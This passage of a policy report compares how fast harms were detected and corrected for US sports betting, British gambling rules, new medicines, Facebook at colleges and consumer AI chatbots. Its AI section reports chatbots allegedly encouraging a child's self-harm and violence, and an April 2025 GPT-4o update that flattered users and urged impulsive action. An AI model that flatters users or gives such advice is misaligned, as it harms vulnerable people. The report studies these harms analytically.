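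Under the Third Circuit's reading, New Jersey could ban micro-bets at sportsbooks while a prediction market kept selling similar contracts to the same customers. That gap gives state legislators less reason to pursue such a ban. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, planned a bill that would give states control of sports prediction markets, to be introduced after the November elections (Tupikova, 2026, *Cruz Plans Bill for State Control of Sports Prediction Markets*).

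The CFTC has also reversed its policy. In May 2024, under the previous administration, it proposed to ban every contract that involves gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or unlawful conduct. Its current chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew that proposal in February 2026. On December 4 the agency approved a rule under which it will review whether such contracts are against the public interest, rather than ban them automatically. The rule takes effect 60 days after it is officially published.

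A day earlier, though, the CFTC proposed restrictions that go further in some ways than those of many states. They would cover advertising, undisclosed paid promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds displays, and credit card funding. If the agency adopts them, they will apply to prediction markets in all 50 states. A single national regulator can correct a product faster than 39 states acting separately, but it can also leave the whole country exposed if it decides not to act. The rules would not cover sportsbooks, so the SAFE Bet Act's ban on credit card deposits would still have to pass Congress.

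### The illegal-market argument

Sportsbooks' main objection to restrictions is that bettors will go to illegal sites. Illegal operators don't have to check a customer's age, honor a self-exclusion list or report suspicious bets to a league. Several Ohio sportsbooks added that they could investigate customers who harassed athletes, and that an illegal bookmaker would have no reason to.

Schuler answered that investigations begin only after the harassment has happened. He also objected that the sportsbooks assumed, without giving any facts, that everyone who made these bets would move to illegal sites. He is right that they gave none, but he also gave no figure for his claim that the "vast majority" of Ohioans gamble only legally.

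Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends on two numbers: the share of the restricted betting that moves to illegal sites, and how harmful a dollar bet there is compared with a dollar bet legally. If the rest of the money is no longer bet at all, the restriction reduces harm as long as

share that moves × relative harm < 1.

If illegal bets are twice as harmful as legal ones, the restriction increases total harm when more than half of the restricted betting moves to the illegal market. If they are five times as harmful, the threshold is one fifth. Neither side in Ohio had an estimate of how much more harmful illegal bets are or how much betting would move.

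The share of bettors who move to illegal bookmakers probably varies a lot between rules. Someone who can no longer bet on a college player's points can still bet on the game, so few customers have a reason to leave. A heavy bettor who reaches a strict deposit limit has a much stronger reason. The objection therefore applies least to the rules that states have already passed and most to the limits that might prevent the worst losses. It is also weak against a ban on late-night notifications, which gives bettors little reason to switch.

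The argument is stronger as a reason to legalize betting in the first place, because people who used to bet with bookies or offshore sites may be safer now, even if much of the legal betting is new. Prediction markets change the argument because a customer who leaves a restricted sportsbook can now move to a federally regulated app more easily than to an illegal site.

### Whether the corrections work

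The Stanford economists tested the two tools that sportsbooks promote most often, voluntary limits and reports of past losses. They recruited 444 people who had bet at least $100 in the previous month and, with their consent, collected their betting accounts' transaction histories. The bettors expected to roughly break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar wagered.

Loss reports failed to correct this optimism because bettors already remembered their losses but thought the future would be different. Voluntary limits failed because few people wanted them. The main reason was that people didn't know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

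The economists also measured self-control by paying participants for each dollar they cut from their betting. They used the value participants placed on this incentive to calculate that the average bettor would pay 0.7 cents to bet a dollar less. That is a tenth of the error from overoptimism, which suggests that most people in the sample bet too much because they misjudge their chances.

Some participants may have a more serious problem than the average indicates. One in five said they bet too much. If they accounted for the whole 0.7 cents, each would pay 3.5 cents to bet a dollar less, about half as much as the average error from overoptimism. The sample came from online ads and included only people willing to share their records, so it may have missed those who hide their gambling.

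These results count against the tools that 29 states require, but they don't show that limits are useless. The study tested whether people choose limits, and didn't cover limits set by a regulator or, as New York's bill proposes, limits that apply unless the customer opts out.

Evidence from other countries on compulsory limits is more encouraging. Sasaki and colleagues cite research finding that Germany's mandatory deposit limits reduced problem gambling and average losses in other kinds of online gambling. In European countries that require customers to set a limit, 20% to 30% set one low enough to matter, and those people lost less. But problem gamblers often got around their limits. Flutter, which owns FanDuel, already caps deposits at £500 a month for customers under 25 in Britain and Ireland, so caps are technically feasible.

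| Tool | Effect found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary limits | little use in the Stanford sample | people don't know how much they will want to bet |
| Loss reports | no useful correction of optimism | bettors already remember their losses |
| Self-exclusion | 50% to 70% of participants report gambling less | few people sign up, and some get around it |
| Mandatory deposit limits | less problem gambling and smaller losses in Germany | not specific to sports betting |
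| Credit card bans | mixed, with the least effect on Australia's heaviest bettors | heavy bettors find other money |

The self-exclusion figure is probably too optimistic, because it relies on self-reports and people who ban themselves from betting have already decided to stop. The credit card result matters for policy because both the SAFE Bet Act and the CFTC's proposal would ban the use of credit cards. A ban might still spare people cash-advance fees, even if they bet just as much.

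The Stanford economists recommend a visible tax on each dollar wagered. States now tax the sportsbook, and the cost is hidden in the odds. A visible tax would raise the price that bettors notice, but nobody in the study faced one, so its effect is a prediction. The tax would also increase a state's income from betting, which would give the state more reason not to discourage betting.

It is also unclear whether Ohio's ban on bets on college players reduced harassment. In an NCAA survey published in November 2025, more than a third of top-division men's basketball players said bettors had harassed them in the past year, so the problem persisted nationally after half the states had restricted these bets. Because states imposed their restrictions at different times, researchers could compare them as they compared launches, but the NCAA would need to ask athletes the same questions every year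 and publish the answers by state.

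## Detection times for British gambling, new medicines and Facebook

The first studies of American bettors' finances came out in July 2024, almost six years after New Jersey's betting apps opened. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. Britain cut the maximum stake on its most notorious betting machines more than 11 years after its modern gambling law came into force. New medicines in the United States that turn out to need a safety warning typically get their first one about four years after approval. Facebook spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006, and a study comparing colleges with and without it appeared in 2022.

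### Britain's corrections since 2005

The Gambling Act 2005 became law on April 7, 2005 and came fully into force on September 1, 2007. One of its three main aims was to protect children and vulnerable adults, according to *Gambling Act 2005*, a summary by the official publisher, TSO. Britain had a national law that covered gambling harm before smartphone betting apps existed.

| Correction | In force | Years since the Act became law | Years since it was fully in force |
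|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum stake on betting machines cut from £100 to £2 | April 1, 2019 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Ban on gambling with credit cards | April 14, 2020 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| Statutory levy on gambling companies | April 6, 2025 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| £5 limit on online slot stakes | April 9, 2025 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| £2 limit for customers aged 18 to 24 | May 21, 2025 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The betting machines, known as fixed-odds betting terminals, predated the Act. They arrived in casinos and betting shops in 1999, according to Public Gaming's *UK Gambling machine climbdown means new rules go ahead in April* (2018), about 20 years before the stake cut. The culture department (DCMS) said in *Government to cut Fixed Odds Betting Terminals maximum stake* that the government planned to replace the lost tax by raising a duty on online gaming companies. This addressed the kind of budget problem that may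 have discouraged American states from restricting betting. Even so, the chancellor scheduled the cut for October 2019. The sports minister resigned over the delay, members of the governing party threatened to vote against the government, and ministers brought the date forward by six months.

The credit card ban took about two years from the first formal advice. In 2018, an advisory board told the Gambling Commission that gambling with borrowed money was a well-established risk factor for harm. The Commission called for evidence in February 2019 and announced the ban in January 2020. Its case rested partly on a correlation. According to its *Protecting consumer safety is at the heart of credit card gambling ban* (2020), 22% of online gamblers who used credit cards were problem gamblers, which doesn't show that the cards caused the problem.

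Measuring the ban's effect took longer than introducing it. The ban began during the first Covid lockdown, which changed both people's finances and their gambling, so the Gambling Commission postponed the full evaluation. NatCen, a research institute, published the evaluation in August 2024 and found that the ban had no impact on high-risk gamblers, as SBC News' *NatCen* (2024) reports.

Online slots had no legal stake limit until 2025, although similar machines in betting shops and casinos had one. According to DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024), the government called for evidence in December 2020, proposed a limit in April 2023, consulted that summer and settled the amounts in February 2024, subject to Parliament's approval. The limits took effect more than four years after the call for evidence (Gambling Commission, *Online slots stake limit guidance*).

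A shortage of data doesn't explain those four years, because the Commission had collected detailed figures since March 2020 from companies with about 80% of the online market. In April 2021 the government also obtained data showing that customers the companies considered high-risk were overrepresented among people who placed large bets.

The same data suggest that the limit will do little for most high-risk customers, who mainly made small bets. Only 0.06% of spins in the year to March 2023 cost more than £5. At the fastest speed the rules allow, one spin every 2.5 seconds, a customer can still stake £120 a minute. Online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025–26, the year the limits began (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). There is no comparison group to show whether it would have risen even more without them.

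The levy replaced voluntary contributions from the industry. Online gambling companies now pay 1% of their gross yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings (InterGame's *Dates set for UK statutory levy online slot stake limits* (2025)). The levy helps pay for treatment and prevention.

Checks on whether customers can afford their losses have taken the longest. When the government announced the cut in machine stakes in 2018, it said the Gambling Commission would propose limits on customers' spending until companies had checked what each customer could afford. In July 2026, the Commission confirmed that it would introduce financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers in stages (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*). A new independent commission is now reviewing whether Britain needs another Gambling Act (Evans, 2026,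 *New commission opens review into whether UK needs a new Gambling Act*).

### What British bank records could show

The Gambling Act took effect everywhere in Great Britain on the same day, so researchers could not compare early and late adopters as they could with American states. For years they relied on surveys instead. Of the 7,756 people questioned for the 2010 British Gambling Prevalence Survey, fewer than 100 had a gambling disorder, which put the rate at 0.7% to 0.9% of the population. Two surveys of that size could reliably detect a rise from 0.8% only if the rate reached about 1.2%, an increase of half.

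In *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues (2021) used records from Lloyds Banking Group instead. Their largest sample covered 6.5 million customers, about a tenth of British adults. They measured gambling as a share of each person's spending or income and compared it with 31 outcomes.

The debt analysis covers about 102,000 customers in the month after the gambling. Among people who spent nothing on gambling, 0.97% had a payday loan, which is a small, short-term loan at high interest. When gambling made up 10% of spending, the share was 1.47%, about 50% higher, and the rate of missed mortgage payments was nearly twice as high. These figures allow for differences in age, gender and income.

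The study tracked deaths among the 6.5 million people from 2014. Among 44-year-old women, 50 in 10,000 of those who spent nothing on gambling died within five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 of those who gambled 30% of their money. The bank's records don't give the cause of death.

Muggleton and colleagues say they have not established that gambling caused any of this. A man whose marriage breaks down may both gamble more and miss mortgage payments because of the breakdown. Comparing gambling in one month with outcomes in the next helps a little, because a payment missed in March can't have caused gambling in February. But heavy gamblers tend to keep gambling heavily, so the man's troubles could have started in January and still produced the same pattern.

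A regulator can still use a correlation to decide which customers to check. Many of the links grew notably stronger once gambling exceeded about 3.6% of monthly spending. That is well above the Canadian threshold of 1% of income, though the two measures differ. An annual check could miss some heavy gamblers for months, because about 7% of the people who spent over 10% of their money on gambling in the spring of 2015 had not gambled at all six months earlier. A regulator can't use the study to estimate how many missed payments a stake limit would prevent.

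The bank data also leave out cash, a weakness that an outside expert, Dr. Volberg, pointed out to the University of Oxford (2021). This matters for Britain because customers could put cash into the betting machines.

The bank's records went back to 2012, so researchers could have found the links with debt by about 2013, eight years before the study came out. The link with deaths would have taken longer to find because deaths took longer to accumulate. The regulator didn't have to wait for publication, since Gambling Commission staff had already commented on a presentation of the research.

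### How soon new medicines get safety warnings

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for sale in the United States from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. The study counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and an official safety communication.

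About a third of the drugs (71 of 222) had at least one event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for half of those drugs it was between 2.5 and 6 years. Psychiatric drugs had events almost four times as often as other drugs, and drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated route had them about twice as often.

The 4.2 years runs from approval to an official action, so it includes all four lags. That is short compared with gambling, but most of the actions were mild. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals.

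Strong corrections take much longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs withdrawn in countries around the world. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of a harmful reaction was four years, and the median time from launch to the first withdrawal was ten. Britain took a similar 11.6 years to cut machine stakes.

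Detection times appear shorter in newer figures, mainly because these include more kinds of safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. At most 12 of the 52 drugs would meet their stricter definition.

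### What a drug regulator has that a gambling regulator lacks

Drug makers generally have to test a drug in at least two controlled trials before selling it, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. American states let betting apps launch without any. A trial would have avoided the dilution in statewide averages. Suppose researchers had recruited 1,000 people who wanted to bet and given a random half of them access to an app. If betting raised delinquency among users from 10.7% to 20.7%, as the New York Fed data imply, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. If the true increase was only 3 points, researchers would have needed about 3,700 people, still far fewer than the millions of credit files that economists later used.

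The trial would have had to last longer than most drug trials, though, because American bettors started missing payments after about nine months. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. Trials this small also miss rare harms. If 500 patients take a drug, a reaction that affects one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring at all.

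The FDA can therefore require more studies after approval. It did so for 97 of the 110 drugs and biologics it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Drug companies must also pass on reports of serious reactions to the FDA, though its database misses many cases because doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily. American sportsbooks generally have no similar duty to report customers who seem to be in trouble.

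Medical records are another advantage, because one patient's file can show both the prescription and the illness. Gambling researchers have to link separate records. *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data* found that most studies that did this matched people by national identity number, which is much easier in countries that use one number across official records.

The FDA can also take a drug off the market, although it seldom needs to. Gambling regulators have some of this power, as Ohio's ban on college player bets showed. In Britain, the Commission could ban credit cards through its own license conditions, but slot limits had to go through Parliament, which is probably one reason they took twice as long.

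### Facebook's launch at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard on February 4, 2004, at Columbia on February 25 and at Stanford a day later. It admitted only students with an email address from a college on its list, and it added colleges one group at a time until it opened to the public in September 2006. These staggered openings let researchers make the same kind of comparison as the American betting launches did.

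*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008. It used difference-in-differences, with colleges whose access to Facebook had not changed as the controls.

Facebook raised an overall index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. They also estimate that it is about a fifth of the harm that losing a job does to mental health. The effect grew with time, and after five semesters of access, students were about 32% more likely to have received a depression diagnosis.

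The more selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already had worse mental health, but trends before launch were similar at the colleges that got it later. Students were also no more likely to answer the survey's sensitive questions after Facebook arrived, which is evidence against the possibility that it only made them more willing to report problems.

The study is also a real example of the older regression hiding growing harm. That method showed a roughly flat effect after launch, while the newer estimators showed the effect increasing.

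Facebook reached a much larger share of the people studied than betting apps did, which made its harm much easier to detect. About 85% of students had joined by September 2005, while betting apps drew in 3.1% of households. For the same effect on each user, a study of betting would need about 750 times as many people. But Facebook's average effect was small, and students at the same college are not fully independent cases. The estimate is 2.6 times its standard error, so even with all the surveys, a study this precise would have had only about a 73% chance of finding a significant result for an effect of that size.

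A reliable answer therefore probably needed data up to about 2008. The mental health study was published in November 2022, some 14 years later and 16 years after the college launches ended in 2006. The launch dates were not hard to find. Facebook listed the first 20 colleges in its 2004 media kit, and in 2015, seven years before the study, *Assembling thefacebook* compiled dates for the first 100. The economists took most of the others from archived copies of Facebook's front page.

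### The four lags compared

| Case | Onset lag | Recording lag | Publication lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sports betting (missed payments) | about 9 months | 3 to 6 months | about 18 months, or almost none | over 18 months by January 2026, with no correction |
| British gambling | unknown | days in bank records | about 8 years for the links with debt | about 2 years for the card ban, over 4 for slot limits |
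| Medicines later withdrawn | part of the 4 years to a first published report | part of the same 4 years | part of the same 4 years | about 6 years |
| Facebook at colleges | probably under a year | up to 6 months | about 14 years | no clear end point |

By these figures, American researchers detected harm from betting unusually quickly for a digital product. Correcting that harm has been slow, which is more typical. Drug regulators are faster mostly at issuing warnings, and they also took years to remove the drugs that proved too dangerous to sell.

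The British timing is the least reliable. People in Britain gambled online before the Act, and the products changed greatly afterward, so 20 years overstates how long the government ignored today's online slots. The limit took five years if counted from March 2020, when the Commission began collecting detailed data. The British response lags also start from official advice or a call for evidence, because no single published finding prompted the rules.

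The medicine figures leave out harms that nobody has found yet, so a drug with an undiscovered side effect counts as one of the two-thirds without a safety event. The six-year response lag is the difference between two medians, so it only roughly indicates how long a typical drug stayed on sale after the first report.

Facebook's response lag has no clear end because the product had changed by the time the study appeared. The data come from a site without many of the features Facebook added later, so a rule based on that data would have applied to a quite different product. The Senate committee hearing on social media and mental health in late 2021, before the study was published in a journal, does not count as a correction.

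The cases also differ in how much evidence counted as detection. Britain banned gambling with credit cards based on surveys and expert advice, while the Facebook date is that of a controlled comparison. By a lower standard, people noticed a possible problem with Facebook almost immediately. Braghieri and colleagues found articles in college newspapers from the time of the launches that hinted at harm to students' mental health.

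## How harms from consumer AI have been detected so far

As with sports betting, early warnings about AI chatbots came long before any controlled study of a whole population. Most came from the families of teenagers and from the companies themselves. Some warnings led to a correction within days and others within about a year, faster than most corrections in sports betting.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

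Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died about seven months earlier, minutes after talking to one of its chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes another suit by two Texas families, who allege that a chatbot told a child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

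Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Court documents cited by KION, a local news station, show that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately public. Because the companies settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a death.

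Unlike one gambler's missed car payment, the chat transcripts in these cases record what the product did. A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but not how often chatbots give such answers or whether the user would have come to harm anyway. JURIST notes, for example, that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and the ban took full effect on November 25. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and later to less. The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators. The ban came about 13 months after Garcia's suit, about as long as Ohio took to act on threats against college athletes. In both cases, the victims were identifiable, and the company and the state acted without waiting for a study with a control group.

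On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Character.AI expected to complete a court-supervised sale by about early December and said it would wind the platform down if no buyer offered to keep it running.

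Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.ai described its business in its filings as unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy therefore should not count as a case of the courts removing a harmful product.

### What OpenAI counted in its logs

A company can use its users' conversations to estimate how common a problem is, which lawsuits don't show. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common three kinds of problems were. The last column of the table applies those estimates to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025).

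| Sign of trouble | Share of users in a week | Per 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, reviewing them with outside clinicians and using a system that flags matching conversations in real traffic.

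OpenAI warns that a system for detecting signs of psychosis or mania in its users has to accept some false alarms to catch many real cases. When real cases are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If 0.05% of users show these signs in a given week, a system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of users, and about three in seven of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI doesn't give its system's error rates.

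Even a perfect count of users in trouble would not show how many are in trouble because of ChatGPT. Suppose 1% of people plan suicide at some point in a year, each for eight weeks. In any given week, about 0.15% of people would be planning it (1% × 8 ÷ 52), the same share that OpenAI found. These inputs are invented, but OpenAI's estimate is compatible with ChatGPT causing some suicidal planning, causing none or preventing some.

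A rise in the share over time would be more informative than one week's level, though it still wouldn't be proof. But OpenAI says its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because it keeps refining its definitions and methods. Researchers who used calls to the gambling hotline had a similar problem when the hotline's phone number changed.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, more than three weeks before it published the estimates. The company estimates that the update cut undesirable responses in these kinds of conversation by 65% to 80%.

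How much OpenAI's update improved GPT-5 depends on how its responses were graded and which older model it was compared with. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of undesirable responses fell from 73% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 8%. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable responses, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures are all based on what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether its users were better off.

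### A four-week trial with 981 people

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial of chatbot use, a kind of test that American states never required for betting apps. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

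On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialized slightly less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less. The finding holds after adjusting for how lonely or dependent they were at the start, but it is still a correlation, because the study did not assign people to different amounts of use.

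The randomized comparisons are better evidence, and the differences were small. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned the engaging voice were less dependent than people assigned text, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But that comparison isn't purely random either, because it adjusts for daily use, which participants chose. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. The voice's total effect could therefore be a smaller reduction in dependence than the adjusted estimate, or even an increase.

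The trial also provides little evidence about the people most likely to be harmed. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Participants were 40 years old on average, and nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end of the trial.

Severe harms were too rare for a trial of this size to detect. At the rates in OpenAI's logs, about one or two of 981 users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and probably no more than one would show signs of psychosis or mania. A trial that compared 500 people who used a chatbot with 500 who didn't would miss even a doubling of either rate.

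### An update withdrawn within days

The fastest correction on record in consumer AI took less than a week. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

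By Sunday the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that many users had complained by then and that the model had supported delusions.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in a controlled comparison, and they seemed to like it. That result helped persuade the company to launch, although some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. A randomized comparison can detect a harm only if someone measures it, and measuring whether people enjoy a product can make a harmful change look like an improvement. A sportsbook would have the same problem if it tested a new type of bet by counting deposits.

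OpenAI reversed the update quickly partly because the increase in flattery was sudden and anyone could see it in an ordinary conversation. It would have been much harder to notice if it had been spread over five smaller updates. OpenAI detected a fault in the product rather than an effect on people, and it gave no estimate of how many users had made a bad decision because of the update.

### What officials did

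The table shows the time from Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 to each step. This starting point is generous because a lawsuit is an allegation, not a finding.

| Step | Date | Months after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to provide information | September 2025 | 11 |
| New York's companion law takes effect | November 5, 2025 | 12 |
| California's SB 243 takes effect | January 1, 2026 | 14 |
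| California's reporting duty begins | July 1, 2027 | 32 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children before and after a product's release (FTC, 2025). Their answers could be valuable because the companies have far more information than outside researchers. But the agency used a power meant for research rather than law enforcement, so the orders did not themselves correct any harm.

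The commission has since opened a wider investigation into AI companies over risks to consumers, which it confirmed in September 2026 (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The subpoenas it issued in October concern safety incidents, not companion apps (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

New York passed its law as part of the state budget. It applies to AI systems that simulate a human relationship over sustained, personalized conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI and have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Garcia's suit may not have been the reason for the law, since the governor's announcement, reposted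 by Flack Broadcasting, cites reports of growing use and warnings from experts.

California moved at about the same speed. California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was introduced on January 30, 2025, three months after the lawsuit, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the governor approved it on October 13. According to Plural Policy's summary, the law lets people sue if they are injured because a company violated it, and it will require operators to report each year on their suicide protocols.

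By July 2026, a bill to amend California's chatbot law had passed one chamber and a committee of the other, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a follow-up bill that would stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that New York's legislature has also passed more chatbot bills, and that the governor has until the end of 2026 to decide on them.

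Lawmakers have responded faster to chatbots than to gamblers' debts, despite weaker evidence. One reason is probably that the chatbot cases involved children. Another may be that requiring a notice and a suicide protocol, unlike limiting betting, costs a state no tax revenue.

Regulating quickly also has risks. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a moral panic. She argues that many of the bills copy ineffective approaches from social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. She favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

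Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the company's own ban a "good first step" but said it hadn't addressed the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. She also said adults can become dependent in the same way. If she is right, a ban could hurt some of the users it is meant to protect, and a state that passed one would need to check for that harm.

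### Where the betting analogy holds

Chatbots and betting apps can both reward engagement, but their financial incentives differ. A sportsbook earns more when a customer loses more. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a heavy user and pays for the computing each conversation needs. Character.AI spent heavily on running its service and took in little revenue. A company charging a flat fee therefore has less reason than a sportsbook to cultivate its heaviest users, though the incentives of one funded by advertising would be closer to a sportsbook's.

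The pressure on chatbots to please users comes partly from how companies train them. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers as an extra training signal, which OpenAI believes probably helped make the model more agreeable. Training can therefore make a product please people in ways that are bad for them, even if nobody at the company intends it or profits from it.

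Heavy use also seems to be concentrated in a minority. Most people in the MIT trial used ChatGPT briefly and a few used it much more, even though everyone had the same daily task. Without the task, the differences would probably have been larger.

This makes serious harm hard to see in population averages, even for a widely used product. Suppose half of all adults use chatbots, and chatbots cause a serious problem in 0.15% of those users. The rate of that problem across all adults would rise by 0.075 percentage points. Goss and Mangrum's study of credit files could reliably detect only rises of about 0.31 points or more, so a study of chatbots would need about 17 times as much data to detect the smaller rise.

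### Where it breaks down

Betting apps launched one state at a time, but ChatGPT opened to nearly the whole United States at once in November 2022, so researchers cannot compare states that had it with states that did not. They can still compare heavy and light users, or places where chatbots are more and less popular, but people choose how much to use chatbots, so any differences may have other causes. Facebook opened to colleges one at a time, which let economists avoid that problem when they studied its effects.

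Chatbots also change several times in the months that harm can take to appear. Bettors took around nine months to start missing payments. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so someone who used ChatGPT for nine months would have talked to about four versions. The MIT trial tested GPT-4o and came out in March 2025. A month later OpenAI had updated the model and reversed the update, and by August it had released GPT-5, so a regulator who read the trial that autumn was reading about an older product.

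Frequent updates make AI products easier to correct. An AI company can restore last week's model overnight, while a state needs a new law or rule to change how sportsbooks operate. Each update also has an exact date, so a company can check its logs for a sudden change on that day, although this works only for harms that appear almost immediately.

Chatbot use also can't be tracked through spending, as the boom in betting was through bank deposits. A customer pays the same $20 subscription whether they use the chatbot for ten minutes a month or six hours a day, and many people pay nothing. Only the company knows how much each person uses it.

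The evidence inside an AI company, though, can be better than a sportsbook's. Users may tell a chatbot that they have missed the rent or feel suicidal, which a betting record can't show. Conversation logs are therefore the richest source on harm from consumer AI, but they are also much harder to share than betting records because they contain people's most private thoughts.

For policy, the biggest difference between chatbots and sports betting is their benefits. People use chatbots to learn, work and get advice, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which short-term use reduced loneliness. Benefits to some users can hide harm to others when results are averaged. If 1% of users became 10 points lonelier on a 100-point scale, 10% became 1 point less lonely and the rest didn't change, average loneliness would stay the same. A study of the average would then find no effect, even though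 the 1% were harmed. A rule that drove away all users would protect the 1%, but it would also take away the benefit to the 10%.

### Which harms would show quickly

The betting record and the AI cases together support only rough estimates of how soon each kind of harm would become visible.

| Harm | Where it would show first | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or bad advice after an update | user complaints and company tests | days |
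| More talk of suicide or delusions | company logs | days or weeks, but only to the company |
| A death after long conversations with a chatbot | families and their lawyers | months for one case, years for a pattern |
| Dependence, or less time with other people | repeated surveys | months or years |
| Debts from following bad financial advice | credit files | a year or more |

Slow harms are the hardest for outsiders to detect. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends has no reason to complain or sue, and may not connect the change to a chatbot. A rise in debt would eventually appear in credit files, but those files don't show who uses a chatbot, and rising prices or layoffs could also have caused the debt.

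### Places and dates that researchers could compare

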